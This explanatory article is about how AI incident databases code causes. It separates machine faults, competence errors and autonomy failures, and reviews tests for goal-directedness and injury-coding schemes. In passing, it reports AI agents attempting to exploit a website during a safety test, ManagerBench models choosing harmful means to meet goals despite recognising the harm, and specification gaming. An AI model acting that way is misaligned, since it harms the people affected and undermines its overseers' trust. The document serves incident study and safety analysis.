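# Coding autonomy failures and machine faults in AI incident databases

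## Incident records, causal codes and the kinds of failure

An AI incident database collects records of events, called incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The idea comes from aviation and computer security, where people pool accounts of accidents and breaches to make future ones less likely. The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, had numbered its incidents up to 1828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that draws on news articles and listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in the same month. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 article, lists the main uses of such records as preventing repeats of past harms, finding new risks, testing whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers.

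Most of those uses depend on knowing what caused the harm. In November 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database listed a self-driving bus that had hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, and a group of AI agents that had tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI during a safety test. A count of "AI incidents" includes both. Whether they should be counted together depends on their causes, and a count can separate incidents by cause only if someone has coded the cause of each one.

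### From a report to a code

The process starts with a report, such as a news story, a court filing or a company's notice. An editor attaches it to an incident record, which can hold several reports, and then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) asks editors to admit an event only if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near harm also counts. It is an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The guide also tells editors to leave out speculative motives and technical claims that the sources do not establish, and usually their own reading of anyone's intent.

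A free-text description of this kind is called a narrative. Coders read narratives and assign codes from a fixed list, so that a computer can count thousands of cases. Occupational injury statistics have worked this way for far longer than AI databases have. Alexander Measure, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives the example of a sanitation worker who was mopping a gym, slipped on the wet floor and broke an arm. In Measure's slides, *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the narrative becomes "fracture" for the nature of the injury, "arm" for the part of the body, "fall, slipping" for the event and "floor" for the source. The code for the source does not record that the floor was wet.

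Coders make such choices using a codebook, which contains written definitions and decision rules. These include selection rules, which specify the code to use when several fit. The mop, the water and the floor all contributed to that fall, so without a selection rule three coders could reasonably record three different sources. Some injury schemes also let coders record a secondary source, a second object or factor that contributed.

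Software now does much of this work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) reports that software assigned 84% of source codes for the 2023 survey year. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes language models that sort AI Incident Database records into several sets of categories, because people can no longer keep up with the volume. But if the codebook has no category for harm that a learned system produced in pursuit of a goal, neither a person nor a model can assign one.

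### One robot, three failures

In an invented example, a warehouse robot carries bins from the shelves to a packing station, across a floor with a painted walkway for workers. The robot hits a worker on the walkway and breaks the worker's ankle. An incident narrative might contain only that, and at least three different explanations would fit it.

A machine fault occurs when a part, program or setting does not do what it was built or specified to do. For example, a robot may keep rolling after its computer sends the stop command because a stuck relay fails to cut the motor's power. A software bug that dropped the stop command would also be a machine fault, as would a speed limit that a technician had set wrongly.

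In another case, the relay works but the camera system makes a mistake. The system learned to recognise objects from photographs, few of which showed people crouching. When the worker bends down to pick up a label, the system classifies the worker as a box, and the robot passes as close as it would to any box. This is a competence error, meaning that a learned system made a mistake and the mistake did not serve a goal that conflicts with what people wanted.

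In the last story, the parts work and the camera system identifies the worker correctly. But the robot's policy, the learned part of its software that selects the next movement, was trained with a reward for deliveries per hour and no penalty for entering the walkway. Cutting across the walkway saves eight seconds, and braking early would lose some of that time, so the robot brakes late. This is an autonomy failure, meaning harm from actions that a learned system chose in pursuit of a goal while its parts worked as built.

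The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and describes two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, people give the system an imperfect substitute for what they want, as the warehouse did when it rewarded speed alone. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. In the report's example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

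The distinction between competence errors and autonomy failures is the harder one to maintain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a similar distinction based on what the system knew. In a "mistake", the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm the developer did not intend. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. In "misalignment", the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, although the paper defines "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned, instinctive bias. An autonomy failure requires a goal but not knowledge of the harm. The speed-trained policy, for example, may contain no representation of a broken ankle.

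A system can recognise that an action is harmful and still choose it. *ManagerBench* (2025), a set of test scenarios, had language models choose between reaching an operational goal by harmful means and avoiding the harm. Many chose the harmful option. The researchers then asked the models which option was more harmful, on a seven-point scale where 1 meant the goal-serving option was much more harmful. For scenarios with harm to people, human raters averaged 2.14 and the models between 1.07 and 2.99. So the models could recognise the harm, and better recognition alone would not have fixed their choices. Investigators can check whether a language model recognises a harm by asking it, which is much harder to do with a robot's motion policy.

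Consistency only partly separates autonomy failures from machine faults. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into bias, which stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, which changes from run to run. They read bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong objective and variance as something closer to an industrial accident. In their tests, failures became less consistent the longer models reasoned or acted. Inconsistent failures are poor evidence of a goal, but a consistent error could be either an autonomy failure or a machine fault, since a camera system that misreads every crouching worker is consistent and has no goal.

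The harm also does not show which kind of failure occurred. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident while a misaligned one may cause none, and that if every unintended outcome counts as misalignment, the word explains any failure. The Toyooka bus crash shows the difficulty. According to the city, the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left and hit the wall, and the cause was under investigation. The steering may have overshot, the sensors may have misjudged the wall, or, if a learned policy steers the bus, that policy may have given too much weight to clearance from the other vehicle. The city's notice is consistent with all three explanations.

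One event can have several causes. Shah and colleagues say that their areas of risk are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. If a policy sends the robot across the walkway on the same day the relay sticks, a codebook has to either record both causes or include a rule for choosing one.

### Automation, autonomy level, learning and goals

People often run four properties of such a robot together, and a coder who does so will find autonomy failures everywhere or nowhere.

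Automation means that a machine does a task that a person would otherwise do by hand. Suppose a robot carries loads along a strip of magnetic tape and waits at every stop for a worker to press a button. It automates the carrying, but it has learned nothing and works alone for only half a minute at a time. It also has no aim that it could pursue by another route, so it stands still if a pallet blocks the tape.

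Autonomy level is how much a system does between points of human involvement, and it depends on the deployment. If the warehouse removes the buttons and lets the same tape-follower run all night, its autonomy level rises from one short trip to a whole shift, though it has gained no learning and no goal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, codes autonomy level by the role of the people around the agent at the moment of failure. Reporters can often observe that role, whereas they can seldom observe a goal.

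Learning means that a system's behaviour comes from data, whereas older machines followed rules that an engineer wrote. Learning does not require automated driving or autonomy. For example, a worker could steer a vehicle by hand while a trained camera system only draws labels on a screen.

A system is goal-directed, roughly, if it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome and changes them when circumstances change, though philosophers and computer scientists have competing formal definitions. A hand-written route planner that uses no training data can search for the quickest path and find another when a shelf is in the way. If it only suggests turns to a human driver, it is goal-directed but involves no learning, no automated driving and hardly any autonomy. These properties are not fully separable, though, because no machine can work unattended for long without some automation.

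The three labels also leave out design errors. Suppose the planner drives the robot itself and takes it across the walkway, exactly as specified. No part failed and no learned system chose the route; the specification was bad. A codebook that aims to cover every case would need a category for such errors.

### Why the cause matters

A stuck relay has to be replaced, and the machine needs lockout while the technician does it. Lockout means cutting a machine's power and locking the switch so that nobody can restart it while someone is within reach. *AUDITA* (2026), which groups public accident data by causal pattern, counts 11 cases of an omitted safeguard, such as lockout not applied or a guard defeated, and seven of unexpected start-up during maintenance. Lockout protects the technician whatever made the robot dangerous, but it doesn't protect a worker who shares the floor with a running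 robot whose policy favours the walkway.

The natural remedy for the misread worker is more and better training data, including photographs of people crouching. For mistakes in general, Shah and colleagues list more capable systems, checks on actions before the system takes them, gradual deployment and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, they list better oversight during training, followed by monitoring and restricted access in case the training fails. For the robot, this means changing what it is rewarded for and monitoring where it goes. Making the robot more capable could worsen the problem, since a better optimiser finds more shortcuts. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a 2026 paper on the tradeoffs within alignment research, makes a related distinction between harms from misdirected competence and harms from incompetence, and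 ties each to a different research programme.

Trends in incident counts are less informative when records mix causes. Suppose a warehouse chain logs 40 collisions in each of two years. In the first year, relays cause 36 and the policy causes four; in the second, relays cause ten and the policy causes 30. The total is unchanged, although relay collisions have fallen by more than two thirds and policy collisions have risen more than sevenfold. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count also depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems and how often each use does harm. Records also differ in how many instances of harm they cover. When the researchers searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching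 records for 2025. They estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because some records summarised many users. Separating the causes would not solve these problems, but without that separation a safety manager cannot tell which remedy is needed, even from a well-adjusted trend.

Legal duties can also depend on the cause of an incident. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, whereas the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act depends first on how serious the harm is.

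### Reliability and validity

The causes that coders assign can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistently independent coders give the same case the same code. Researchers usually report it as kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Validity is how well the code matches what happened.

Coders can apply a code reliably and still be wrong. Suppose the warehouse manager, who has not seen the robot's logs, writes that "the robot malfunctioned and struck an employee". Ten coders look up "malfunctioned" in the codebook and enter a machine fault. They agree perfectly, but all ten are wrong because the true cause was the reward for speed. More training or a clearer codebook would make coders more consistent without correcting the error. Poor reliability also limits validity, because if two coders give one case different codes under a rule that allows only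 one, at least one of them is wrong.

The usual check on accuracy catches only some of these errors. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the Bureau of Labor Statistics built a "gold standard" from 1,000 injury cases. Three experts in different regions coded each case without conferring or seeing the earlier codes, and reviewers in the national office settled the disagreements. The bureau treated the result as the truth. This is a good test of whether ordinary coders read narratives well, but the experts had only the narratives to go on. Experts coding the warehouse robot case in the same way would very likely choose "machine fault" too.

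Reports of AI incidents often lack the facts needed to tell one cause from another. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on what investigators need, notes that databases built on news reports lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools the system used. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) give the example of two cars of the same model, one that crashes after braking for no reason on a highway and another that crashes after misidentifying a stop sign. Reports of such crashes often don't include enough technical detail to distinguish the two causes. Sometimes the details exist but are unavailable to outsiders. When the system kept no log or someone destroyed it, nobody can recover them, and Paeth and colleagues expect that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps of this kind.

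One set of codes in the AI Incident Database allows for this uncertainty. Coders mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and record their reasons along with the passage of the report they relied on. A later editor can then change the label as evidence comes in. If a witness said that the robot always cut that corner, coders could mark the warehouse collision as a potential autonomy failure, but they would still need to decide what evidence would make it a known one.

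## Tests for telling goal-directed behaviour from a fault

A coder can record the warehouse collision as a known autonomy failure only with evidence that the robot's parts worked as built and that it crossed the walkway because crossing served a goal. Engineers have long-established ways to check parts. Tests for a goal are newer, and computer scientists have mostly tried them on simulated mice and small grids.

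### Departure from specification

Engineers usually look for a fault by comparing what a part did with its specification. If the specification requires a relay to cut the motor's power within a tenth of a second of a stop command, and the relay stays closed, it is faulty. An investigator can establish this from the specification and the relay, without a theory of goals.

Two road-vehicle standards from ISO, the international standards body, show how much this test covers. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives sensor failure as an example. Engineers who apply the standard assume that the vehicle would be safe if it behaved as intended, so they look for departures from the intended behaviour.

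The assumption does not hold for a car that steers by camera. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that remain when a system has none of those faults. ISO attributes these hazards to "functional insufficiencies" in the specification or in performance. A specification is insufficient if, for example, it does not fully define a cruise control's following distance and the car then drives too close to the one in front. Insufficient performance comes from a limit of the technology, such as a sensor's short range. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes, although nothing has broken. ISO calls the circumstance that set off the mistake a triggering condition and records it separately from the weak recognition that it exposed.

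For the warehouse robot, the stuck relay falls under ISO 26262, while the camera system's mistaking a worker for a box is a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448. The policy rewarded only for speed is probably an insufficiency of specification, because the warehouse left the walkway out of the reward. But the hand-written route planner that crosses the walkway exactly as its designers specified belongs in the same category. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises the scope of ISO 21448 as incomplete requirements and technical limitations, neither of which is a category for goals. The standard mentions goals, such as staying between the lane markings, but treats them as parameters of what the developer intended. A coder who used the two standards could therefore separate machine faults from everything else, but would file design errors and autonomy failures together.

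The test also needs a specification, and a learned policy may not have a complete one. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that developers use training data in place of a detailed specification of safe behaviour. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a crouching person, for example. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended different safety requirements depending on whether engineers can specify a function, so that the standard would not rule out functions they cannot specify.

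A coder could therefore take several things as "the specification", and the result of the test depends on which one they choose. The robot's policy doesn't depart from its trained weights, because the computer runs them exactly, or from the reward, since it earned a high one. It does depart from a purchase contract that required the robot not to hit anyone. The practical choice is to apply the test only to parts and programs that have written requirements of their own. A departure from those requirements then establishes a machine fault. If there is no departure, the coder still has to choose between a misperception, a bad design and a goal.

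### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns a distinction by the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. An observer who takes Dennett's physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent that will act on its beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for predicting a falling stone, and the intentional stance works better for predicting someone running to catch a bus.

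In the calculation, a "device" is a system that the observer describes with a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is one that the observer describes by a goal. The observer works out how probable the recorded actions are under each description. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the actions averaged over a set of possible goals, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over a set of possible mechanical rules. The agents in the model sometimes make mistakes, so clumsy behaviour can still count as goal-directed.

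Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative logarithm of the probability of its moves was 18.16 if it was modelled as a device and 11.31 if it was modelled as an agent with a goal. Lower values mean higher probability, and the gap of 6.85 means that the moves were about 940 times as probable for an agent. When the triangle ran in circles, the values were 18.01 for a device and 37.48 for an agent, so the moves were hundreds of millions of times as probable for a device.

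Such a ratio is called a Bayes factor. Suppose investigators have logs of ten trips by the warehouse robot. Crossing the walkway would have saved time on six trips and lost time on four, and the robot crossed only on those six. One explanation is a policy that seeks speed and takes the faster route 90% of the time. The other is a steering fault that sends the robot onto the walkway on 60% of trips, whether or not that saves time.

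$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.6^{6} \times 0.4^{4}} \approx \frac{0.349}{0.00119} \approx 292$$

The ten trips are 292 times as likely if the robot was seeking speed as if it had a steering fault. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the robot was seeking speed is 99.7%. If steering faults of this kind were 50 times as common as speed-seeking policies, the probability would still be 85%.

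A news report would describe only the trip that ended in a broken ankle. Crossing saved time on that trip, so the Bayes factor in favour of speed-seeking is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. That makes speed-seeking 60% likely if the two explanations start out equally likely, but about 3% likely if faults are 50 times as common, so the coder's classification would mostly reflect their prior beliefs.

The result also depends on which explanations the investigators include. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Treating it as an agent with a single goal explained this worse than treating it as a device (92.14 against 64.49), but treating it as an agent that may switch goals explained it far better (30.30). Evidence of a goal also does not rule out a fault. Suppose a corrupted floor map shows the walkway as open floor. A robot with an acceptable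 goal would then cross whenever crossing was faster, and the ten trips would look the same. Investigators would therefore have to check the map before calling the collision an autonomy failure.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this comparison looks only at what a system actually did. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for blocking the water, so the comparison could class it as an agent. They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would stay the same in a wider pipe.

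Their example is a mouse on three squares in a row, starting in the middle. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. The experimenters then move the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, which swaps the two probabilities, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese starts going left, whereas a clockwork mouse with its wheels set to the right keeps going right.

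Further experiments can identify the goal. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which indicates that position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies decisions and objectives under strong assumptions, including that the agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenters can make each change in a way the agent can take into account. The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include in their model. If they leave out the cheese, the mouse's position looks like the goal.

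Most trained policies fail this test on their own. Kenton and colleagues compare them to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy usually stops learning when training ends, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the policy's actions had different effects.

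For the warehouse robot, the experiment would repeat the training in a simulated warehouse where crossing the walkway adds eight seconds to the trip. If the new policy stays off the walkway, the old one crossed because crossing was fast. The experiment needs the developer's training setup. A relay considered together with its engineers would pass the same test, so a codebook would need a rule that counts training as part of the system but excludes human design.

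*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition but loosens it. A system has "functional agency" if it generates actions, models their outcomes and adapts. A self-driving car that adjusts its driving to the conditions around it counts as adapting, so a policy that has stopped learning can qualify. The looser test is easier to check, but it covers most self-driving cars, whether or not a goal contributed to a given crash.

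### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a policy $\pi$ and a goal written as a utility function $U$,

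$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$, where $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The candidates $\pi'$ are models of a system that pursues $U$ with some level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses the one that predicts best.

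Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts "towards the cheese" with probability 0.8, and its average log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. For a model that guesses at random, it is $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the same MEG, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

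Scores on the measure are lower for goals that are easy to reach. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that were optimal for goal regions of different sizes. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 with the smallest region to 18.9 with the largest. In the warehouse, if nearly every route to the packing station crosses the walkway, a crossing is weak evidence that speed was the robot's goal.

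MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can compute MEG from observations alone, because the method requires running various policies in the system's environment. A low score may also mean only that the tester chose the wrong goal. If goals can concern the system's own outputs, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, so it would be pointless to use MEG to measure whether a chatbot aims at the text it writes.

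A more practical approach is to grade a system by questioning and testing it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. The test grades a system's purpose, foresight, volition and commitment over time. To grade purpose, testers check whether the system keeps its goal when the situation is ambiguous or when someone tries to redirect it. The grades are meant as thresholds for managing the risk of a whole system. They could make a goal-based explanation of an incident more plausible, but they don't establish the cause of a particular collision.

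### Wrong goals and lost capabilities

A goal-directed system can still cause harm through a competence error, so coders also need to know whether its goal was wrong. A goal can be wrong because the specification was flawed or because the system learned the wrong goal in training, and these two causes leave different evidence.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In a well-known case, programmers wanted an AI to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but the AI learned to turn the red brick upside down. The warehouse robot trained for speed is another example.

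In goal misgeneralisation, the specification can be correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues tested an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. The agent had learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. The warehouse equivalent would be a robot that loses reward for entering the walkway but trains only on floors where the walkway runs along the left wall. It might learn to keep right, and then drive down the walkway when someone repaints it on the right.

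Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system that exploits a bad reward function scores well on it, while a system that has learned the wrong goal from a good one scores badly. An investigator who has the reward function can therefore tell the two cases apart by scoring the system's behaviour during the incident. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both problems.

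A competence error differs from both because the capability itself fails. When Shah, Varma and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. With the misleading bot, it still steered skilfully around obstacles but went to the wrong places. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting, and that its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a system as capable of a task if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well, and call this definition provisional. A language model in the same paper is a minor example of goal misgeneralisation. After seeing examples that each had two unknown variables, it responded to a request to evaluate 6 + 2 with "What's 6?" and then gave the right answer, so it could do the sum but had learned to ask a question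 first.

Langosco and colleagues used the comparison of agents and devices to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from a fault numerically. In a small maze, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorised one route, and moved at random when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.0674. The method can distinguish a wrong goal from a lost capability, at least when the maze has few squares and every possible goal is listed. The researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

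Goal-directed behaviour is also harder to tell from a fault in some systems than in others. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities and goals are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, as the robot's camera system did. More varied training data is the remedy for the misread worker, but it can also correct a wrong goal. Their coin-collecting agent, which had learned to run to the end of the level, improved greatly when just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. Greater skill, though, can make a wrong goal more harmful, as with the speed-trained robot. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a policy that plans with a biased model of what is rewarding, and would pursue the wrong goal more competently if it had a better model of what its actions do.

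### Three objections

Goals help explain some failures, even though every learned behaviour is also software running as written and a sceptic could call every failure a software defect. Orseau and colleagues accept that an observer can describe any physical system either by its mechanism or by a goal, but they argue that one description is often far more useful. A mechanical description of the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "It wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. For a stuck relay, a goal adds no predictive power to the mechanical description. The distinction also matters in practice, because a technician who searched the speed-trained policy for a faulty line of code would not find one when the error is in the reward. In ISO 21448, ISO similarly accepts that functional insufficiencies could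 be read as systematic faults, but keeps the two apart because they need different countermeasures.

Attributing a goal to a system may be only a useful way to describe it. On Dennett's view, which MacDermott and colleagues adopt, an observer may do this when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. Two observers with different background knowledge could then disagree about the same robot without either being wrong. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective in this sense. A thermostat is a borderline case of goal-directed behaviour.

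But useful descriptions make predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Langosco and colleagues thought their coin agent might be heading either right or for the wall at the end of the level, so they built levels in which it could pass through the wall. It went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there, which ruled out the second explanation. The test didn't require deciding whether the agent really wanted anything, and the definition by Shah, Varma and colleagues requires neither a desire nor an internal representation of the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends similar rigour in research on "AI scheming", where it describes the evidence as hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or an account of the mechanism. The objection does show that goal-directedness comes in degrees, so a codebook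 with a yes-or-no code has to set a cut-off by convention.

The system may also have followed a bad instruction. Suppose the shift manager tells the robot to use the walkway because the main aisle is blocked. The robot's parts work and its behaviour is goal-directed, but the manager chose the walkway. MacDermott and colleagues note that analysts can fully recognise an instruction-following system's goal-directedness only if they include the instruction among the variables they test. Investigators can test the instruction by changing it. If the robot stops using the walkway when the manager withdraws the order, the order explains the crossing; otherwise, the robot's policy explains it.

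The instruction "Get there as fast as you can" is a harder case, because the manager supplied the goal and the robot chose the means. This still fits the definition of an autonomy failure, since the robot chose the harmful action, but the instruction contributed. ISO 21448 offers a way to record both. It treats foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a highway function in a city, as a possible triggering condition, separate from the weakness it triggers.

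### Facts that each test needs

Some of these tests require logs, which news reports usually lack, and some require the system's reward function or permission to experiment on it. Investigators with access to logs can meet more of these requirements than people working from news reports, and coding rules based on the tests have to allow for that difference.

| Test | Facts needed | Usually in a news report? |
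|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, as in ISO 26262 | Written requirements for the part or program, and an inspection of what it did | No, unless an official or company has published a finding |
| Functional insufficiency, as in ISO 21448 | Evidence that no part malfunctioned, and the condition that triggered the behaviour | The condition sometimes, the state of the parts seldom |
| Specification gaming | The reward or stated objective, the system's score on it, and the outcome people wanted | Only the outcome people wanted |
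| Goal misgeneralisation | The reward, the training conditions, and evidence that the system could still do the intended task | No |
| Agent or device, as in Orseau and colleagues | A record of many actions and what the system sensed, plus a list of possible goals and mechanisms | No, usually one event |
| Adaptation, as in Kenton and colleagues | Experiments that change what the actions do, often with retraining | No |
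| MEG, as in MacDermott and colleagues | The system's policy or a record of its choices, a way to run other policies in its environment, and possible goals | No |
| Bad instruction | The wording of the instruction, and ideally the system's behaviour without it | The wording sometimes, if a user has published it |

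## How occupational injury schemes record what caused an injury

Statisticians who count workplace injuries have long worked from thin reports. An employer may describe a broken ankle in one sentence, and a coder has to identify the cause from that description, without running experiments to confirm it. Their coding rules are therefore good evidence of what a coder can learn from an ordinary report. They are weaker evidence of what an AI database should contain, because the statisticians wrote them for injuries involving equipment such as ladders and forklifts.

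The main American scheme is the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System, or OIICS. According to CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics released OIICS in 1992 and based it largely on a national standard from 1962. The bureau's *Occupational Injury and Illness Classification Manual* sets out the codes for a survey of injuries and illnesses and a census of deaths. The same codes have to work for both, although survey reports are often incomplete and the census often has detailed narratives.

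### The five fields

Coders who follow CDC's *Coding Selection Rules*, which reproduce the bureau's 2012 manual, fill in five fields: the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source and the secondary source. The rules define the two source fields together as the objects, substances, equipment and other factors that were responsible for the injury or that precipitated the event.

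In practice, the source is usually whatever touched the worker, although "responsible" could mean many things. If a box falls off a forklift and hits someone, the box is the source and the forklift is the secondary source. If the box hits someone while still on the forks, the forklift is the source, because coders treat a vehicle's load as part of the vehicle.

Hospitals use the International Classification of Diseases, whose external-cause codes tend to combine the event with a broad type of source. CDC notes that separate codes for the event and the source allow far more detail. The National Safety Council's *Detailed nonfatal data over 2021-2022*, for example, lists forklifts as the source of 73 work-related deaths in the US in 2022, and forklift injuries mostly fall under two events, transportation incidents and contact with objects or equipment. With separate codes, an analyst can count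 all the forklift injuries or all the transportation incidents without choosing between them in advance. An AI database could use the same structure to record what a system is in one field and what went wrong with it in another.

### Rules for choosing one code

Most injuries involve more than one object, and the selection rules determine which ones coders enter. When part of a machine, tool or vehicle injures someone, coders enter the whole object as the source. If a saw blade cuts a worker, the source is the saw, unless the blade had come off. This rule keeps counts for saws together but removes detail about faults. If the warehouse robot breaks an ankle because a relay stuck, the source is the robot. The coder would not enter the relay as the secondary source either, because it is part of a machine already entered.

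Another rule covers a worker who hits two objects in quick succession. If a rolling vehicle throws someone against a post and nobody can tell which caused the injury, coders choose the moving object over the stationary one. If both objects were moving, or neither was, they choose the one the worker touched last.

For events, the manual has an order of precedence:

1. Violence and other injuries by persons or animals
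2. Transportation incidents
3. Fires and explosions
4. Falls, slips, trips
5. Exposure to harmful substances or environments
6. Contact with objects or equipment
7. Overexertion and bodily reaction
8. Nonclassifiable

When two of these events occur, coders enter the one listed first. If an explosion knocks a worker off a ladder, they record an explosion. The order is a convention that spares coders from judging which contributed more to the injury, so recording the explosion doesn't mean that it contributed more than the height of the ladder. Even the bureau's experts still disagree about some cases.

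Coders presume that injuries from the normal tasks and actions of the injured worker and co-workers are accidental, unless they have information to the contrary. For example, they would code "co-worker dropped a crate on employee's foot" as accidental because nothing in the narrative suggests intent.

A coder can apply nearly all of these rules using facts a bystander could have seen, such as what moved and what touched the worker. When a rule involves a reason for acting, such as intent, the coder can use the default in most cases.

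### A death under a driverless forklift

In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator in a water bottling company's warehouse. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) gives the investigators' account, based on preliminary data.

The forklift navigated using lasers on the vehicle and reflectors around the warehouse. When its sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker cleared the obstacle. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and set off the sensors. The manufacturer's manual instructed workers to press the emergency stop before removing anything. Pressing it kept the forklift still until somebody reset it by hand. If a worker skipped this step, the forklift resumed its task as soon as the obstacle was gone.

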